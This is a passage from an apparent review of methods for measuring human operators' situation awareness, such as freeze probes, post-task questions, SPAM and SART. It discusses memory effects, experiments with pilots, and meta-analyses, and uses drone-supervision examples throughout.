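Endsley replied to this and other criticisms in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015). She agrees that operators use reminders and other aids to keep up with information, but she regards these as ways of gaining awareness, not awareness itself. Her main argument against the situated view is that operators making time-critical decisions need knowledge they have already put together in memory. Two drones 100 meters apart, flying toward each other at 10 meters per second each, will meet in five seconds. An operator who must first find and compare their altitudes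 has little time left to act. The operator also needs a reason to check the altitudes, and knowing where to find them does not provide one.

Endsley's argument is convincing for converging drones but weaker for battery problems, which operators usually have minutes to act on. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, largely agrees with Endsley about the critics' mistakes, and relates the difference between working memory and long-term memory to how quickly information changes. The charging pads never move, so an operator can learn their positions once. A battery reading from three minutes ago is out of date, so looking again is better than remembering it. Failure to recall is most worrying when the operator would have no time to look, so researchers could estimate, for each question, how long the operator would have to act and how long it would take to find the answer.

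Looking things up also works better for Level 1 facts than for understanding and projection. The battery column can show the charge of drones 4 and 6, but the operator has to work out that both will need the same pad in ninety seconds, unless the software calculates it.

### Awareness spread across people and machines

Stanton, Stewart and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, go further and attribute awareness to the whole system of people and equipment. In their example, a firefighter carries a gas analyzer into a building. The analyzer detects a dangerous level of gas, and the firefighter reads it and decides to leave. The incident commander, who never sees the reading, sees the firefighter pause in the doorway and orders the crew back. Each has different information, which has to be compatible with what the others have but not identical to it.

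In this account, one part of the system can make up for a gap in another. If the bridge supervisor does not know drone 6's charge, the drone's computer still tracks it and will send the drone home at 25%. Conversely, the supervisor may know that a crane has just moved next to the bridge, and would answer a question about it correctly, but a drone could still hit the crane if the supervisor had no way to enter it into the route-planning software. Salmon and Plant (2022) extend the distributed account to automated vehicles, where the machine holds a large share of the information.

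Endsley objects that inanimate things are not aware of anything. Displays and computers are sources of information, and information that the decision maker does not know about is not situation awareness. She also argues that the distributed view makes awareness seem sufficient whenever the information is somewhere in the system. This is a danger in a drone control room, where a company could claim that it was fully aware of a failing battery because a server had logged the voltage, even though nobody had seen the reading and no software had acted on it.

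Stanton and colleagues have a partial answer. They define distributed awareness as "activated knowledge for a specific task", so a log entry that nobody uses would not qualify. They also attribute awareness to the gas analyzer only in the limited sense that it holds relevant information, and they do not dismiss the awareness of individuals. Endsley allows that an artifact could have awareness if it were a cognizant and independent decision maker. A gas analyzer is not one. A drone that decides when to fly home is closer to being independent, but that does not make it cognizant.

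Researchers can use post-task questions without settling this dispute, provided they remember that the answers concern only the supervisor. *State-Of-Science*, a review of the competing models, recommends choosing a model to suit the problem. Testing supervisors makes sense when the aim is to find out whether a new display informs them better. A researcher deciding whether a low battery should trigger an alert or an automatic return also has to trace what information the drone, the software and the supervisor each had at the time, and what they exchanged.

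### Knowledge that operators cannot report

Operators may also know things they cannot put into words. Fracker distinguishes explicit measures, in which people report what is in conscious memory, from implicit measures, which test whether events influence what people do next. Post-task questions are explicit measures. Suppose an operator routes drone 3 around the part of the deck where two other drones lost GPS, but later cannot say where the failures happened. The detour suggests that the failures influenced the operator, but the operator's answer to a post-task question would not show this.

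Endsley's own theory allows that an operator may act correctly and still have few details to report. In her chapter on theory in Garland and Endsley, she explains that experienced people can match a few familiar cues to a type of situation and retrieve the right action in a single step, with very little attention. In the same volume, Leo Gugerty and William Tirre compared explicit and implicit measures of situation awareness in one paper and examined the mental abilities associated with each in another.

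Pew describes an experiment by Busquets and colleagues that used an implicit test. Pilots approached an airport with two runways while a second aircraft seemed to be heading for the other runway. Just before the pilot's final approach, the second aircraft turned toward the pilot's runway, and the researchers timed how long the pilot took to avoid the other aircraft. In a drone study, the researcher could make one drone drift into another's path and time the operator's response.

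Implicit tests are also ambiguous. The operator may respond quickly because they had been following both drones, or because the sudden movement caught their eye. Pew acknowledges a related difficulty with planting false instrument readings, since how quickly people notice them depends partly on what they were attending to at the time.

The opposite problem is that operators can report things they did not know during the mission. Fracker compares this to the difference between a battlefield general and an armchair general, who has time to think and may reach quite different conclusions. While answering the questions, a bridge operator might work out for the first time that drones 4 and 6 were about to need the same pad. The answer would earn full marks for projection, although the operator had not made that projection during the mission. Fracker warns that this can make a system look better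 than it is, because the system may give people enough information to reason well afterward but not enough to keep up at the time.

### When poor awareness becomes the explanation

Suppose drone 6 runs out of power and lands in the river, and an investigator blames the supervisor's poor situation awareness. The only evidence of poor awareness is that the supervisor let this happen. John Flach, in his chapter in Garland and Endsley, calls this kind of reasoning circular. The term "situation awareness" was first used to describe how well people keep up with events, but it is now used to explain why those events happened.

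Flach compares situation awareness to caloric, a substance that scientists once believed carried heat between objects. They abandoned caloric but kept the calorie because it was still a useful measure. Similarly, the percentage of correct answers could be useful even if no separate thing called awareness inside the operator makes missions succeed. Billings agrees that deficient awareness does not cause anything. He would look for more specific causes, such as diverted attention, faulty spatial perception or too little time to collect information.

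Factual questions partly avoid circular reasoning because they provide evidence about awareness that is separate from the accident. But the reasoning becomes circular again if a researcher explains wrong answers by the operator's poor awareness, since the wrong answers are the evidence for it. To explain them, the researcher has to find out what went wrong, for example that the operator spent six minutes rescuing drone 2 and did not look at the others.

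Knowing how a mission ended can also create a misleading link between operators' answers and their success. An operator who watched drone 6 land in the river can infer that its battery was low, while one whose drones all returned may assume that every battery was fine. The link would be more convincing if operators' scores in some missions predicted their performance in others.

Fracker proposes another test of a measure. Scores should drop when people have to spread their attention over more objects, unless they compensate by working harder, so the researcher has to measure effort as well. If neither scores nor effort change as expected, the measure may be invalid, or the theory behind the prediction may be wrong.

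### Separating the operator's failure from the display's

Pew's distinction between ideal and attainable awareness becomes more useful with his third category, actual awareness, which is what the operator knows. Suppose drone 6 has 23% of its charge left, but its radio link froze a minute ago and the screen still shows 31%. An operator who answers "31%" has read the display correctly but is wrong about the drone. Their actual awareness of the charge matches what was attainable but falls short of the ideal, so more training in reading the battery panel would not help.

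If the screen shows 23% and the operator answers "60%", Pew would attribute this gap between attainable and actual awareness to individual ability and training. Billings, however, suspects either the training or the way the system presents information when even expert operators regularly miss something on the screen. If the number was small, gray and in a corner, it would be unfair to blame only the operator for missing it, even though it was technically available.

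Pew and Billings also define the attainable level a little differently, and the difference matters when one operator supervises several drones. Billings imagines a perfect observer who has taken in all the available information, while Pew allows for ordinary human limits. Eight drones with six readings each give 48 changing values, more than any real person could keep track of. By Billings's standard, nearly every operator falls short. To apply Pew's, a researcher could first measure how much experienced operators can report under favorable conditions.

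Ideal awareness can also include hindsight. Pew says that experts may define it after the fact, and Billings considers it unattainable for that reason. Hindsight is a particular risk when questions are written after an accident. Drone 6's charge at 2:05 p.m. may seem crucial to an investigator who knows that the drone crashed at 2:12, but at 2:05 the charge was one of 48 values, and perhaps nothing had made it stand out.

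### An operator who cannot recall a battery level

Suppose an alarm sounds when a drone's charge falls to 30%, and the operator then checks that a pad is free before the drone turns back at 25%. The mission stops with drone 6 at 43%. The operator cannot say how much charge drone 6 has, but would have responded correctly to the alarm a few minutes later.

This operator lacked Level 1 awareness of the battery charge by Endsley's definition, though they may have understood correctly that no drone needed to return yet. They were aware of the charge by Chiappe and colleagues' definition if they knew where to find the figure and could have read it quickly. Stanton and colleagues would consider the battery monitor, the alarm and the operator together, and might find that the system had the information it needed.

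Whether the gap is dangerous depends on the operator's next decision. It probably isn't if they only have to wait for the alarm. But suppose they are about to send drone 6 to a pier that will use 20 percentage points of charge. The drone would reach its 25% limit and set off the alarm when the work was only about two-thirds done, so the operator needs to check the charge before sending it. A confident wrong answer is more worrying here than a blank, because an operator who realizes they don't know the charge will probably look, while one who wrongly believes it is 70% may not.

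The failure to answer shows that the operator could not report the charge when asked, but not why, and the possible reasons call for different remedies.

| Possible reason | Evidence that would support it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The display was missing the figure or showed an old one | Log of what was on the screen | Repair the display or radio link |
| The operator never looked | No glances at the battery panel in eye-tracking data | Training or a more prominent display |
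| The operator looked and then forgot | Correct answers when the question comes sooner | Ask earlier, or show the figure when the operator needs it |
| The operator relied on the alarm | Prompt, correct responses to alarms in other missions | None, if the alarm is reliable and early enough |

A good response to a low-battery alarm would not show that the operator had been following the battery, because the alarm itself indicates that the charge is low. To find out whether operators follow the battery, a researcher could silence the alarm in a few simulated missions. Operators who still notice the falling charge in time were checking it themselves. The others were depending on the alarm and would not notice the low charge in time if the alarm failed during a real flight.

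## Experiments on memory, delay and interruption

If an operator reads the battery level but soon forgets it, they should answer more accurately when the question comes sooner. Endsley had reason to look for this effect because short-term memory loses unrehearsed material in about 30 seconds. If answers depended on short-term memory, an operator could answer the first one or two questions during a freeze but would have to guess at the rest.

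### Accuracy during a six-minute stop

Endsley tested this in air combat simulators at the aircraft manufacturer Northrop and describes the experiment in her chapter in Gilson and colleagues. The participants were twelve former military fighter pilots with an average of 3,310 flying hours. In each trial, two pilots tried to enter territory that four others defended. The simulators stopped at a random moment, and all six pilots answered a set of 26 questions in random order. The same question could therefore come ten seconds after the stop in one trial and four minutes after it in another, which let Endsley plot error size against delay. Fifteen trials gave her about 90 answers to each question.

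Endsley could check only ten of the questions against the simulator's records, because eleven had no stored true values and five needed someone's judgment. The ten included heading, altitude, airspeed, fuel and weapons. Errors did not grow significantly with delay on any of them, and she concluded that the pilots could still report what they knew five or six minutes after the simulation stopped.

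This result directly supports final-state questions, because the pilots answered questions of that kind. Each stop ended the trial and a new trial followed, so the pilots did not return to the interrupted fight. A researcher would use nearly the same procedure by halting the bridge inspection at a random moment, hiding the displays and asking about that moment.

The experiment with pilots gives much less support to retrospective questions. The pilots spent the whole stop answering, without waiting, doing other work or seeing later readings. Endsley warned that delays or other activities could interfere with their knowledge, particularly if they carried on with the task. A bridge operator who answers a question about 2:05 p.m. at the end of the mission has kept watching the same batteries run down, and may confuse the 43% they saw at 2:05 with the 39% they saw at 2:07 or the 34% they saw at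 2:10.

Fracker suggested that errors may also have stayed level because the pilots inferred some facts from experience when they saw the question, without having been aware of them before the stop. Someone who knows how high enemy fighters usually patrol can give the same estimate after ten seconds or after five minutes. Endsley's explanation was that experts store meaningful information in long-term memory, unlike the random letters and digits used in most memory experiments. Her data fit both explanations, and giving the questions to pilots who had not flown the trial would have helped to distinguish between them.

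The choice of pilots and questions also limits how far the results generalize. Each pilot had already answered the questions in 18 practice trials, and many had trained extensively in the simulator. Many of the ten questions were about Level 1 facts, so the experiment provides little evidence about how long understanding or projection lasts. Endsley's *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, the journal version of the work, concludes that the technique "does not suffer from limitations of human memory". That conclusion is too broad for an experiment with ten questions and a dozen experienced pilots. A student who has supervised drones for twenty minutes might forget much sooner.

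### Performance after a freeze

Post-task questions cannot interrupt the work, but this is an advantage over freezes only if freezes do harm. Endsley tested for harm in a second experiment with the same combat task, also reported in Gilson and colleagues. This time the fight resumed after each freeze. Twenty-five former fighter pilots formed five teams of six, with five pilots serving on more than one team. The simulation froze once, twice or three times in a trial, for 30, 60 or 120 seconds each time. Each team flew all nine combinations twice, plus six trials with no freeze, for a total of 120 trials across the five teams.

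She compared how many enemy aircraft the two attackers destroyed and how many of their own they lost. None of the differences was statistically significant. Each p-value below, calculated from her test statistics, is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if freezes had no effect.

| Comparison | Enemy aircraft destroyed | Own aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|
| Any freeze against none | 0.20 | 0.98 |
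| Number of freezes | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| Length of freezes | 0.10 | 0.51 |

The pilots also seemed untroubled by the freezes. Some resumed the sentence they had been speaking when the simulation stopped, and often they could not remember afterward whether there had been a freeze. The freezes interrupted both sides equally, which might have hidden an effect, but Endsley reports finding no harm in another study where pilots fought computer-controlled opponents.

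However, kills and losses are crude measures. A pair of attackers can lose only zero, one or two aircraft, and the number depends on tactics, luck and the defenders' skill. This makes mission results a poor way to detect a small disturbance from a freeze, as well as a poor guide to awareness. Endsley also treated the 120 trials as independent, although the same five teams flew all of them. She was somewhat cautious about the result herself and wanted more tests.

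A freeze might affect a drone supervisor differently from a fighter pilot. A two-minute pause gives the supervisor time to think, and a supervisor who works out during the freeze that drones 4 and 6 will need the same pad can reroute one of them as soon as the displays return. The freeze would then improve performance, but the total number of photographs taken during the mission might not show the improvement. A better check would be to compare what supervisors do in the first minute after a freeze with what they do at the same point in an uninterrupted mission.

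If a team's simulator can pause, the possible effect on performance is only a weak reason to give up freezes, unless the pause itself would help the operator.

### Expecting to be questioned

People may work differently if they know questions are coming. This concern applies to post-task questions as much as to freezes, and perhaps more, because post-task questions come at a predictable time.

Endsley tested whether expecting an interruption affects performance in an experiment with six former fighter pilots, reported in Garland and Endsley. Each pilot flew alone against four computer-controlled aircraft in 15 trials. In five trials, Endsley told the pilot that she would measure only performance. In the other ten, she said that the simulation might stop for questions. It stopped in five of those, once per trial, for two minutes. The pilots destroyed almost the same number of aircraft in all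 three conditions (p = 0.86). They were shot down slightly more often when they expected a stop that didn't happen, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). Afterward they said that the warning had made no difference to them.

Six people are too few to rule out a modest effect, even over 90 trials. Endsley also measured only whether expecting questions changed the pilots' results in combat, not whether it changed what they knew. A bridge operator who expects a question about batteries might check the battery panel every minute and still take as many photographs as before. That operator would then score higher on the questions than someone working normally.

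The experiment could not have detected this, because a researcher cannot score the knowledge of people who never answer any questions. One solution is to question participants without warning. Fracker notes that a researcher could end the mission after the first freeze and never use the same participant again, though he thought this might be impractical because so few pilots are available for research. Student volunteers are easier to find, so a drone study could stop their first mission without having mentioned any questions, ask one set, and compare their scores with those of a group told to expect questions.

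### Longer delays and known outcomes

Endsley writes in Gilson and colleagues that people quickly forget their earlier misperceptions as the real picture unfolds, and that a questionnaire after the trial reliably captures awareness only "at the very end". For example, an operator inspecting a bridge might believe for three minutes that drone 5 is photographing a pier, when it has lost GPS and is hovering under the deck. The operator then notices the mistake and moves the drone. If asked ten minutes later what drone 5 was doing at 2:05, the operator may answer correctly because of what they found out at 2:08, and the researcher would wrongly record good awareness at 2:05.

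An experiment by Kibbe (1988), which Fracker describes, tested this kind of recall. Volunteers watched a display that warned of five types of threat to an aircraft, each of which appeared several times. Some tracked a moving target at the same time. Afterwards, the volunteers marked on a timeline of the flight when each threat had appeared, and estimated how often they had seen each type. They placed severe threats more accurately than mild ones. Tracking a target did not affect the accuracy of the timelines, but the volunteers who did it underestimated how often the threats had appeared, while those who only watched the display overestimated it.

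The timelines showed no difference between people who only watched for threats and people who also did a tracking task, which is surprising because a second task ought to reduce awareness of threats. Fracker offers three explanations. The people with only one task may have known more at the time and then forgotten it. The others may have given the tracking task only their spare attention, or they may have worked harder to keep up with both. Kibbe did not measure effort and had no results for tracking alone, so could not check whether tracking had suffered. The forgetting explanation is the troubling one for drone research, because a display that kept supervisors better informed at 2:05 could show no advantage at 2:20, after everyone had forgotten the details. Asking some of the volunteers immediately would have tested the forgetting explanation.

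Fracker cites research showing that as time passes, people become more likely to recall untrue things about an event, and that these errors tend to be reasonable inferences from what they still remember. A supervisor who remembers that drone 2 lost its radio link near the crane may infer that drone 3, which flew the same route, lost its link there too, and mistake this inference for a memory. Such inferences will often be right, which makes them hard to distinguish from memories. Experienced operators will infer correctly more often, so a retrospective score may rise with general knowledge of drones even if awareness during the mission does not.

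Knowing how things turned out can also bias memory, as psychologists have found in other settings. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. A retrospective Level 3 question likewise requires operators to recall what they had predicted.

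Evidence from aviation is less direct. Endsley mentions a trial of the AMRAAM air-to-air missile in which pilots rated their own awareness. A later analysis by Venturino, Hamilton and Dvorchak found that ratings given after the trial were highly correlated with performance. Endsley takes this as a sign that success made the pilots think they had been well informed. That is plausible, but well-informed pilots should also win more often, which would produce the same correlation. Success is less likely to distort answers to factual questions, because feeling successful does not help someone recall the altitude. However, people may still work out some answers from the outcome.

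None of these experiments involved supervising drones, so it remains uncertain how quickly a supervisor's answers deteriorate. A fairly simple experiment could test this. Every operator would fly the same bridge mission up to 2:05. A third would stop there and answer questions at once, a third would stop there and answer the same questions ten minutes later, and a third would keep flying until 2:15 and then answer the questions about 2:05. Comparing the two groups that stopped early would show the effect of time alone. Comparing the two that answered late would show how much the later events added to that effect or masked it. The last group could also be split between missions in which drone 6 gets home and missions in which it crashes, to test whether the ending changes what operators recall about its battery.

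### Covered and uncovered displays

Even a question asked immediately requires some memory if the display is hidden. Gonzalez and Wimisberg (2007), in *Situation Awareness in Dynamic Decision Making*, measured this effect by hiding the display from some people and leaving it visible to others.

Thirty-six volunteers ran a simulated water plant with 23 connected tanks. They had to move water through chains of tanks before a series of deadlines, using no more than five pumps at a time. Each person completed 18 trials over three days. The simulation paused twice at random in every trial, and participants had two minutes to answer as many questions as they could. During the pauses, the display went blank for 17 participants and stayed visible for the other 19, who could therefore look up many of the answers.

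| Type of question | Correct with display hidden | Correct with display visible |
|---|---|---|
| Perception (Level 1) | 42% | 75% |
| Comprehension (Level 2) | 33% | 43% |
| Projection (Level 3) | 44% | 46% |
| All questions | 39% | 57% |

People who could not see the display scored 33 percentage points lower on perception questions than those who could. This difference gives a rough idea of how much an operator might be able to find but not recall, which Chiappe and colleagues think recall tests wrongly ignore. Yet people who could see the tanks and pumps still got a quarter of these questions wrong. Some may have misread the question or made mistakes under the time limit. Whatever the reasons, they presumably affected the other group too, so a researcher should not attribute all of that group's errors to memory.

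A visible display hardly helped participants with projection. They could look at the tanks throughout the pause and still not know how much water they would fail to deliver. This supports the argument that looking things up is a poor substitute for understanding, at least in an unfamiliar task. It also suggests that a dark screen does little harm to scores on final-state questions about the future. Scores for map positions and battery readings would fall the most.

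Over the 18 trials, scores improved with practice when the display was hidden but not when it was visible, and the improvement was in perception and comprehension. Gonzalez and Wimisberg suggest that people with a hidden display came to rely on their growing knowledge of the task, and that they may have learned from the questions what to watch. Participants may instead have learned the answers, because water arrived at the same times and in the same tanks in every trial. A drone study that repeated one mission would have the same problem. By the fourth flight, an operator might know that drone 5 always loses GPS at the third pier and could report it without looking.

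### Does the score depend on working memory?

Working memory is the limited ability to hold information in mind briefly while using it. It varies from person to person, so a test that relies on recall may favor people who have more of it. In *Situation in Mind*, Taylor and Selcon objected that researchers reason in a circle when they measure awareness by recall because awareness involves memory, and then treat good recall as a sign of good awareness.

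Studies disagree on whether working memory is related to answers to freeze questions. Endsley and Bolstad (1994) and Sulistyawati and colleagues (2011), who tested fighter pilots, found little or no relation, while Durso and colleagues (2006) and Cak and colleagues (2019) found one. According to Gonzalez and Wimisberg, Durso's group also found that answers given with the information hidden did not improve on cognitive tests in predicting performance, but answers given with it visible did. This would be expected if hiding the information turned the questions into another memory test.

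Gonzalez and Wimisberg's participants took a test of spatial working memory before they started. They saw a series of rotated letters, judged whether each was a mirror image, and then recalled which way the top of every letter had pointed. In the group with hidden displays, people who did well on this test tended to answer more questions correctly, with a correlation of about 0.66. In the group with visible displays, the correlation was only 0.22 and not significant.

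The evidence that the two groups differ is weak. A correlation can be significant in one small group and not in another without the two being reliably different. With 17 and 19 people, a gap of this size would arise by chance about 13% of the time, and the researchers' own test for a difference between the groups was not significant either. Their experiment makes it likely that memory ability affects scores when the display is hidden, but it doesn't establish whether the effect is smaller when the display is visible.

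Expertise could explain part of the disagreement between studies. Experienced people can store familiar information in long-term memory and retrieve it quickly, so they depend less on working memory. For example, a pilot with 3,000 hours recognizes four separate dots as a formation. In the water plant study, the correlation between memory and scores weakened over the 18 trials, which fits this explanation. But expertise cannot be the whole explanation, because Cak and colleagues also studied pilots.

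The choice of memory test also matters. In earlier work with the same water plant, Gonzalez and her colleagues found that the rotated-letter test predicted how well people ran the plant, but a test based on reading sentences did not. Running the plant is a spatial task, like much of drone supervision, so a researcher who used only the reading test might wrongly conclude that memory had no influence on answers about where the drones were.

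Unreliable scores can also hide a link with memory. Fracker had people without pilot training monitor aircraft in a simple combat simulation on two consecutive days. During freezes, one aircraft disappeared, and participants had to show where it had been or say whether it was friendly, hostile or neutral. Scores on the two days correlated at 0.49 for identity and only 0.13 for location. A measure's expected correlation with even a perfect memory test is at most the square root of the measure's reliability, which is about 0.7 for identity and 0.36 for location. A small study could easily miss a link that weak. According to Garland and Endsley, Endsley and Bolstad found much more consistent scores, but in a test of only four people.

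Gutzwiller and Clegg found that people with better working memory did better on Level 3 questions but not on Level 1 questions. Their results are especially relevant to drone research because they asked their questions at the end of trials. In the thesis that began this work, *Individual differences in working memory affect situation awareness*, Gutzwiller (2011) studied novices because researchers knew little about how working memory affected them.

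This is the reverse of what we would expect if post-task questions mainly tested recall, because the link with working memory should then be strongest for plain facts. Gutzwiller and Clegg's novices may have needed working memory to think ahead, since they had no experience of what usually happens next. In the water plant, the link was slightly stronger for perception than for projection, but it was not significant for either. People who had seen the same schedule of deliveries many times could predict the next one from habit. The lack of a link at Level 1 is only mildly reassuring, because by the end of a trial the details may have faded even for people with good working memory.

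The questions can still be valid if scores are linked to working memory, because people who can hold more in mind may actually keep better track of eight drones. The link becomes a problem when a different group uses each display, because the group with better memories may make its display look better. A short spatial memory test before the first mission would reveal such an imbalance. Having every operator use both displays avoids most of the problem.

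## Reviews comparing post-task questions with freezes, live questions and self-ratings

None of the memory experiments compared post-task questions with freezes directly, so the best evidence comes from reviews that combine many studies. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (*Human Factors*, online 2019, print 2021), Endsley combined 243 papers that used SAGAT, SPAM or a variant of either.

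In Endsley's review, studies that asked questions only at the end of a trial detected expected differences less often than studies that used freezes, but the end-of-trial scores had the highest average correlation with performance. Both results depend heavily on how Endsley counted the studies.

### How Endsley scored the studies

Endsley's sensitivity figure for a measure is the percentage of studies in which awareness scores differed significantly between conditions in the expected way. For example, researchers might expect experts to know more than novices, or a new display to inform people better than an old one.

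Predictiveness is whether people with higher awareness scores also perform better. A paper earned one point if it reported at least one significant positive correlation between awareness and performance, half a point if its best result was marginal (a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10), and no points otherwise. Endsley also calculated an average correlation for each measure, but she included only significant and marginal correlations because, she argued, not all awareness is relevant to all performance. For example, knowing the drones' battery levels should have little effect on how sharp their photographs are.

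### Sensitivity when the questions come last

Sensitivity was 73% in the 20 studies that asked questions only at the end of trials, against 89% in 119 studies with freezes. Endsley reported this difference as significant (z = 2.02, p = 0.02). That p-value is from a one-sided test, which checks only whether freezes are better. The two-sided value is about 0.04.

The result also depends on very few studies. Marginal results again counted as half a point, so 73% is 14.5 points out of 20. If one more of the 20 studies had detected its expected difference, the two-sided p-value would have been about 0.15.

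Even if the gap is real, it doesn't prove that operators had forgotten the answers. Studies with several freezes per trial collect more answers, so they can usually detect smaller differences. The tasks and participants also differed, and researchers may have chosen to ask at the end because their trials were short or their budgets were small. A single percentage for all 20 studies also can't show whether final-state questions work better than retrospective ones, which a drone researcher would especially want to know.

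Sensitivity also depended on how researchers combined the answers. It was 81% in studies that added all the answers into one total, 91% in those that scored each question separately, and 92% in those that scored each level. We would expect this if new displays often improve one kind of knowledge at the expense of another, as in the example of the display with prominent batteries and a small map.

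However, part of the advantage of separate scores may come from how Endsley counted studies, because a study counted as sensitive if it had even one significant result. If two displays are equally good, a single test of the total score has a 5% chance of a false positive, while three independent tests, one for each level of situation awareness, have about a 14% chance of at least one. The case for separate scores is still good, but the gain is probably less than ten percentage points.

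### Correlations with performance

Post-task (end-of-trial) scores had the highest mean correlation with performance, at 0.533, compared with 0.459 for SAGAT and 0.411 for SPAM. But the post-task mean comes from only four analyses, and leaving out non-significant correlations inflates all three means.

Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, reanalyzed 38 of the papers that Endsley had used. They included all 241 correlations that the papers reported in detail, 124 of which Endsley's rule would have excluded. The mean correlation across all measures fell from 0.46 to 0.29.

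If we pick two operators at random, the one with the higher awareness score will also be the better performer about 65% of the time when the correlation is 0.46, and 59% of the time when it is 0.29. Chance alone would give 50%.

Small samples make the problem worse. The median sample in the 38 papers was 24 people, and at that size a correlation must reach about 0.27 to be even marginally significant in a one-sided test. A study of 24 people could therefore never contribute a lower value to Endsley's average, even if the true correlation was zero. With 12 people, the minimum is about 0.40.

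The points for predictiveness have a similar flaw. A paper earned full marks if any of its correlations was significant, even if that was only one out of ten. If the true correlation is 0.29, a study of 24 people has a 41% chance of finding it significant. The typical paper reported three correlations, which raises the chance of at least one significant result to 79%.

Other researchers have simulated this kind of filtering. *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* notes that filtering in the published literature is usually less extreme than in a simulation, because journals publish some non-significant findings. Endsley's averages, however, excluded all non-significant findings.

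Bakdash and colleagues found similar overestimation for end-of-trial questions and SAGAT, while the two averages for SPAM were closer together. The filter could therefore partly explain the order of the three measures. Endsley's confidence interval for the end-of-trial average, 0.522 to 0.545, is far too narrow for four analyses. If each had 24 participants, sampling error alone would give an interval of roughly 0.36 to 0.67, which easily includes the averages for SAGAT and SPAM.

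Ten of the 38 original papers wrongly treated repeated measurements from the same people as if they came from different people. One of these studies had ten participants but tested a correlation of 0.32 as if there were 54, and reported a p-value below 0.02. With ten participants, the p-value would be about 0.37.

Endsley's reason for leaving out some correlations is still reasonable. Averaging every reported correlation mixes pairs that ought to be related, such as knowledge of battery levels and the number of drones that run out of power, with pairs that have no obvious connection. The average of 0.29 could therefore be too low for a well-chosen pair. But statistical significance is a poor guide to which pairs are relevant, because it also depends on chance and sample size. Researchers should decide which pairs to test before they see the results.

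The 0.29 could also be too high. Bakdash and colleagues counted 139 correlations, across 14 papers, that researchers had evidently tested but either left out or described only as non-significant. An average can't include these results without their values.

In a separate systematic review, Bakdash and five coauthors (2021) collected 678 results from 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness. The average correlation between awareness and performance was 0.26, and the plausible range for an individual result ran from −0.15 to 0.60. They concluded that improving awareness may not meaningfully improve performance. A drone company that buys a display because it raises awareness scores should therefore check separately whether missions go better.

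### How a measure can detect less and correlate more

End-of-trial questions could be both less sensitive and more strongly correlated with performance, because sensitivity depends on differences between conditions, while a correlation with performance usually depends on differences between people. Suppose that, with either of two displays, the best operators inspecting a bridge answer 80% of the questions correctly and the weakest answer 50%, and that the best also inspect more piers. The scores would then predict performance well but show no difference between the displays. Good spatial memory could produce this pattern if it helps people both run the mission and recall it afterwards.

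Operators could also strengthen the correlation by inferring their answers from the outcome, if good outcomes are easier to reconstruct than bad ones. This is less of a problem for questions about the final state of drones that are still flying.

The statistical filter is a simpler explanation. A single set of questions per trial gives noisy scores, which makes differences between displays harder to detect. Noise should also weaken correlations, but the average can still be high if it includes only the significant ones. Four analyses are too few to tell which explanation is right, so the average correlation of 0.533 is a poor reason to choose post-task questions.

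### SAGAT and SPAM on equal terms

Endsley reports a sensitivity of 94% for SAGAT and 64% for SPAM. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) repeats both figures in its review of earlier reviews.

The 94% sensitivity for SAGAT comes from 64 studies that used freezes, had adequate samples and scored the questions separately or by level. Endsley had long recommended these practices, so it is useful to know how SAGAT performs when researchers follow them, but she did not exclude SPAM studies on similar grounds. Without the exclusions, SAGAT's sensitivity is 85.5% across 152 studies, which reduces its gap with SPAM from 30 percentage points to 21.5.

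SAGAT still performs better in Endsley's review, but she invented it, so she is not a neutral judge. A review like this requires many judgments, such as which differences the researchers should have expected and which designs are too weak to count. Other people ran most of the studies, which makes the overall result more credible, but an independent team could reasonably have made different judgments.

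Percentages of significant results also don't account for the size of the studies or of the differences they were meant to detect. If SPAM researchers tended to study subtler changes to a display, SPAM would have lower sensitivity even if it were an equally good measure. A fairer test would give both sets of questions to operators flying the same missions with the same pair of displays.

### Asking during the mission with SPAM

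With SPAM, the operator gets a signal that a question is ready and accepts it when they have a moment. The question then appears on the screen, or a researcher asks it aloud.

The response time is informative because the displays stay visible and the operator can look up many of the answers. If the question is "Which drone will need a charging pad next?", a supervisor who has been following the batteries might answer in two seconds, one who knows where to look in five, and one who has lost track of the fleet in fifteen.

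If operators can postpone questions, a supervisor who is rescuing drone 2 will probably wait until the drone is safe before accepting one, so the researcher learns little about what the supervisor knew during the emergency. Endsley raises this objection and also points to correlations between SPAM scores and workload. A slow answer may mean that the operator did not know about the batteries, or only that they were busy. With post-task questions, the researcher can stop the mission in the middle of the emergency.

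Live questions can also disrupt the work. According to Moens and colleagues, Endsley found negative effects on performance or workload in 6 of 15 studies that used SPAM, but in none of the 11 that examined SAGAT. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although finding no significant harm does not prove there was none. Endsley's own experiments with fighter pilots were too crude to detect a small disturbance. Moens and colleagues also cite a construction study in which SPAM was less intrusive than SAGAT.

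A live question can change what a drone operator does next. If a researcher asks about drone 5's GPS, the supervisor may look at drone 5, discover that it is stuck and rescue it, so the question improves the mission being measured. Post-task questions avoid this, but one set of questions at the end cannot show when the supervisor lost track, so a researcher who needs to follow awareness through a long live flight may still prefer SPAM.

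### Self-ratings with SART

SART is easier to use than any factual test because the questions are the same for every task and there is no need for ground truth. In the full version, operators give ten ratings from 1 to 7. Three are about the demands of the situation, such as its complexity and how quickly it changes. Four are about the attention they could supply, including their concentration and spare mental capacity. The remaining three are about their understanding, including the quantity and quality of the information they had. The score is

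SART = understanding − (demand − supply),

where each term is the sum of its ratings. Possible scores run from −14 to 46.

The formula mixes awareness with workload. Suppose a bridge supervisor's ratings for a quiet mission add up to 15 for understanding, 8 for demand and 16 for supply, for a score of 23. In the next mission, two drones lose GPS. The supervisor still rates their understanding at 15, but demand rises to 17 and supply to 18, so the score drops to 16. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that the supervisor understood less in the second mission.

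Endsley's meta-analysis *The Divergence of Objective and Subjective Situation Awareness* (2020) examined whether self-ratings agree with factual tests in studies that used both. According to Moens and colleagues' summary, some studies found moderate correlations between SART and SAGAT or SPAM scores, but most found no significant correlation. Results for the Crew Awareness Rating Scale, another self-rating questionnaire, were similarly inconsistent.

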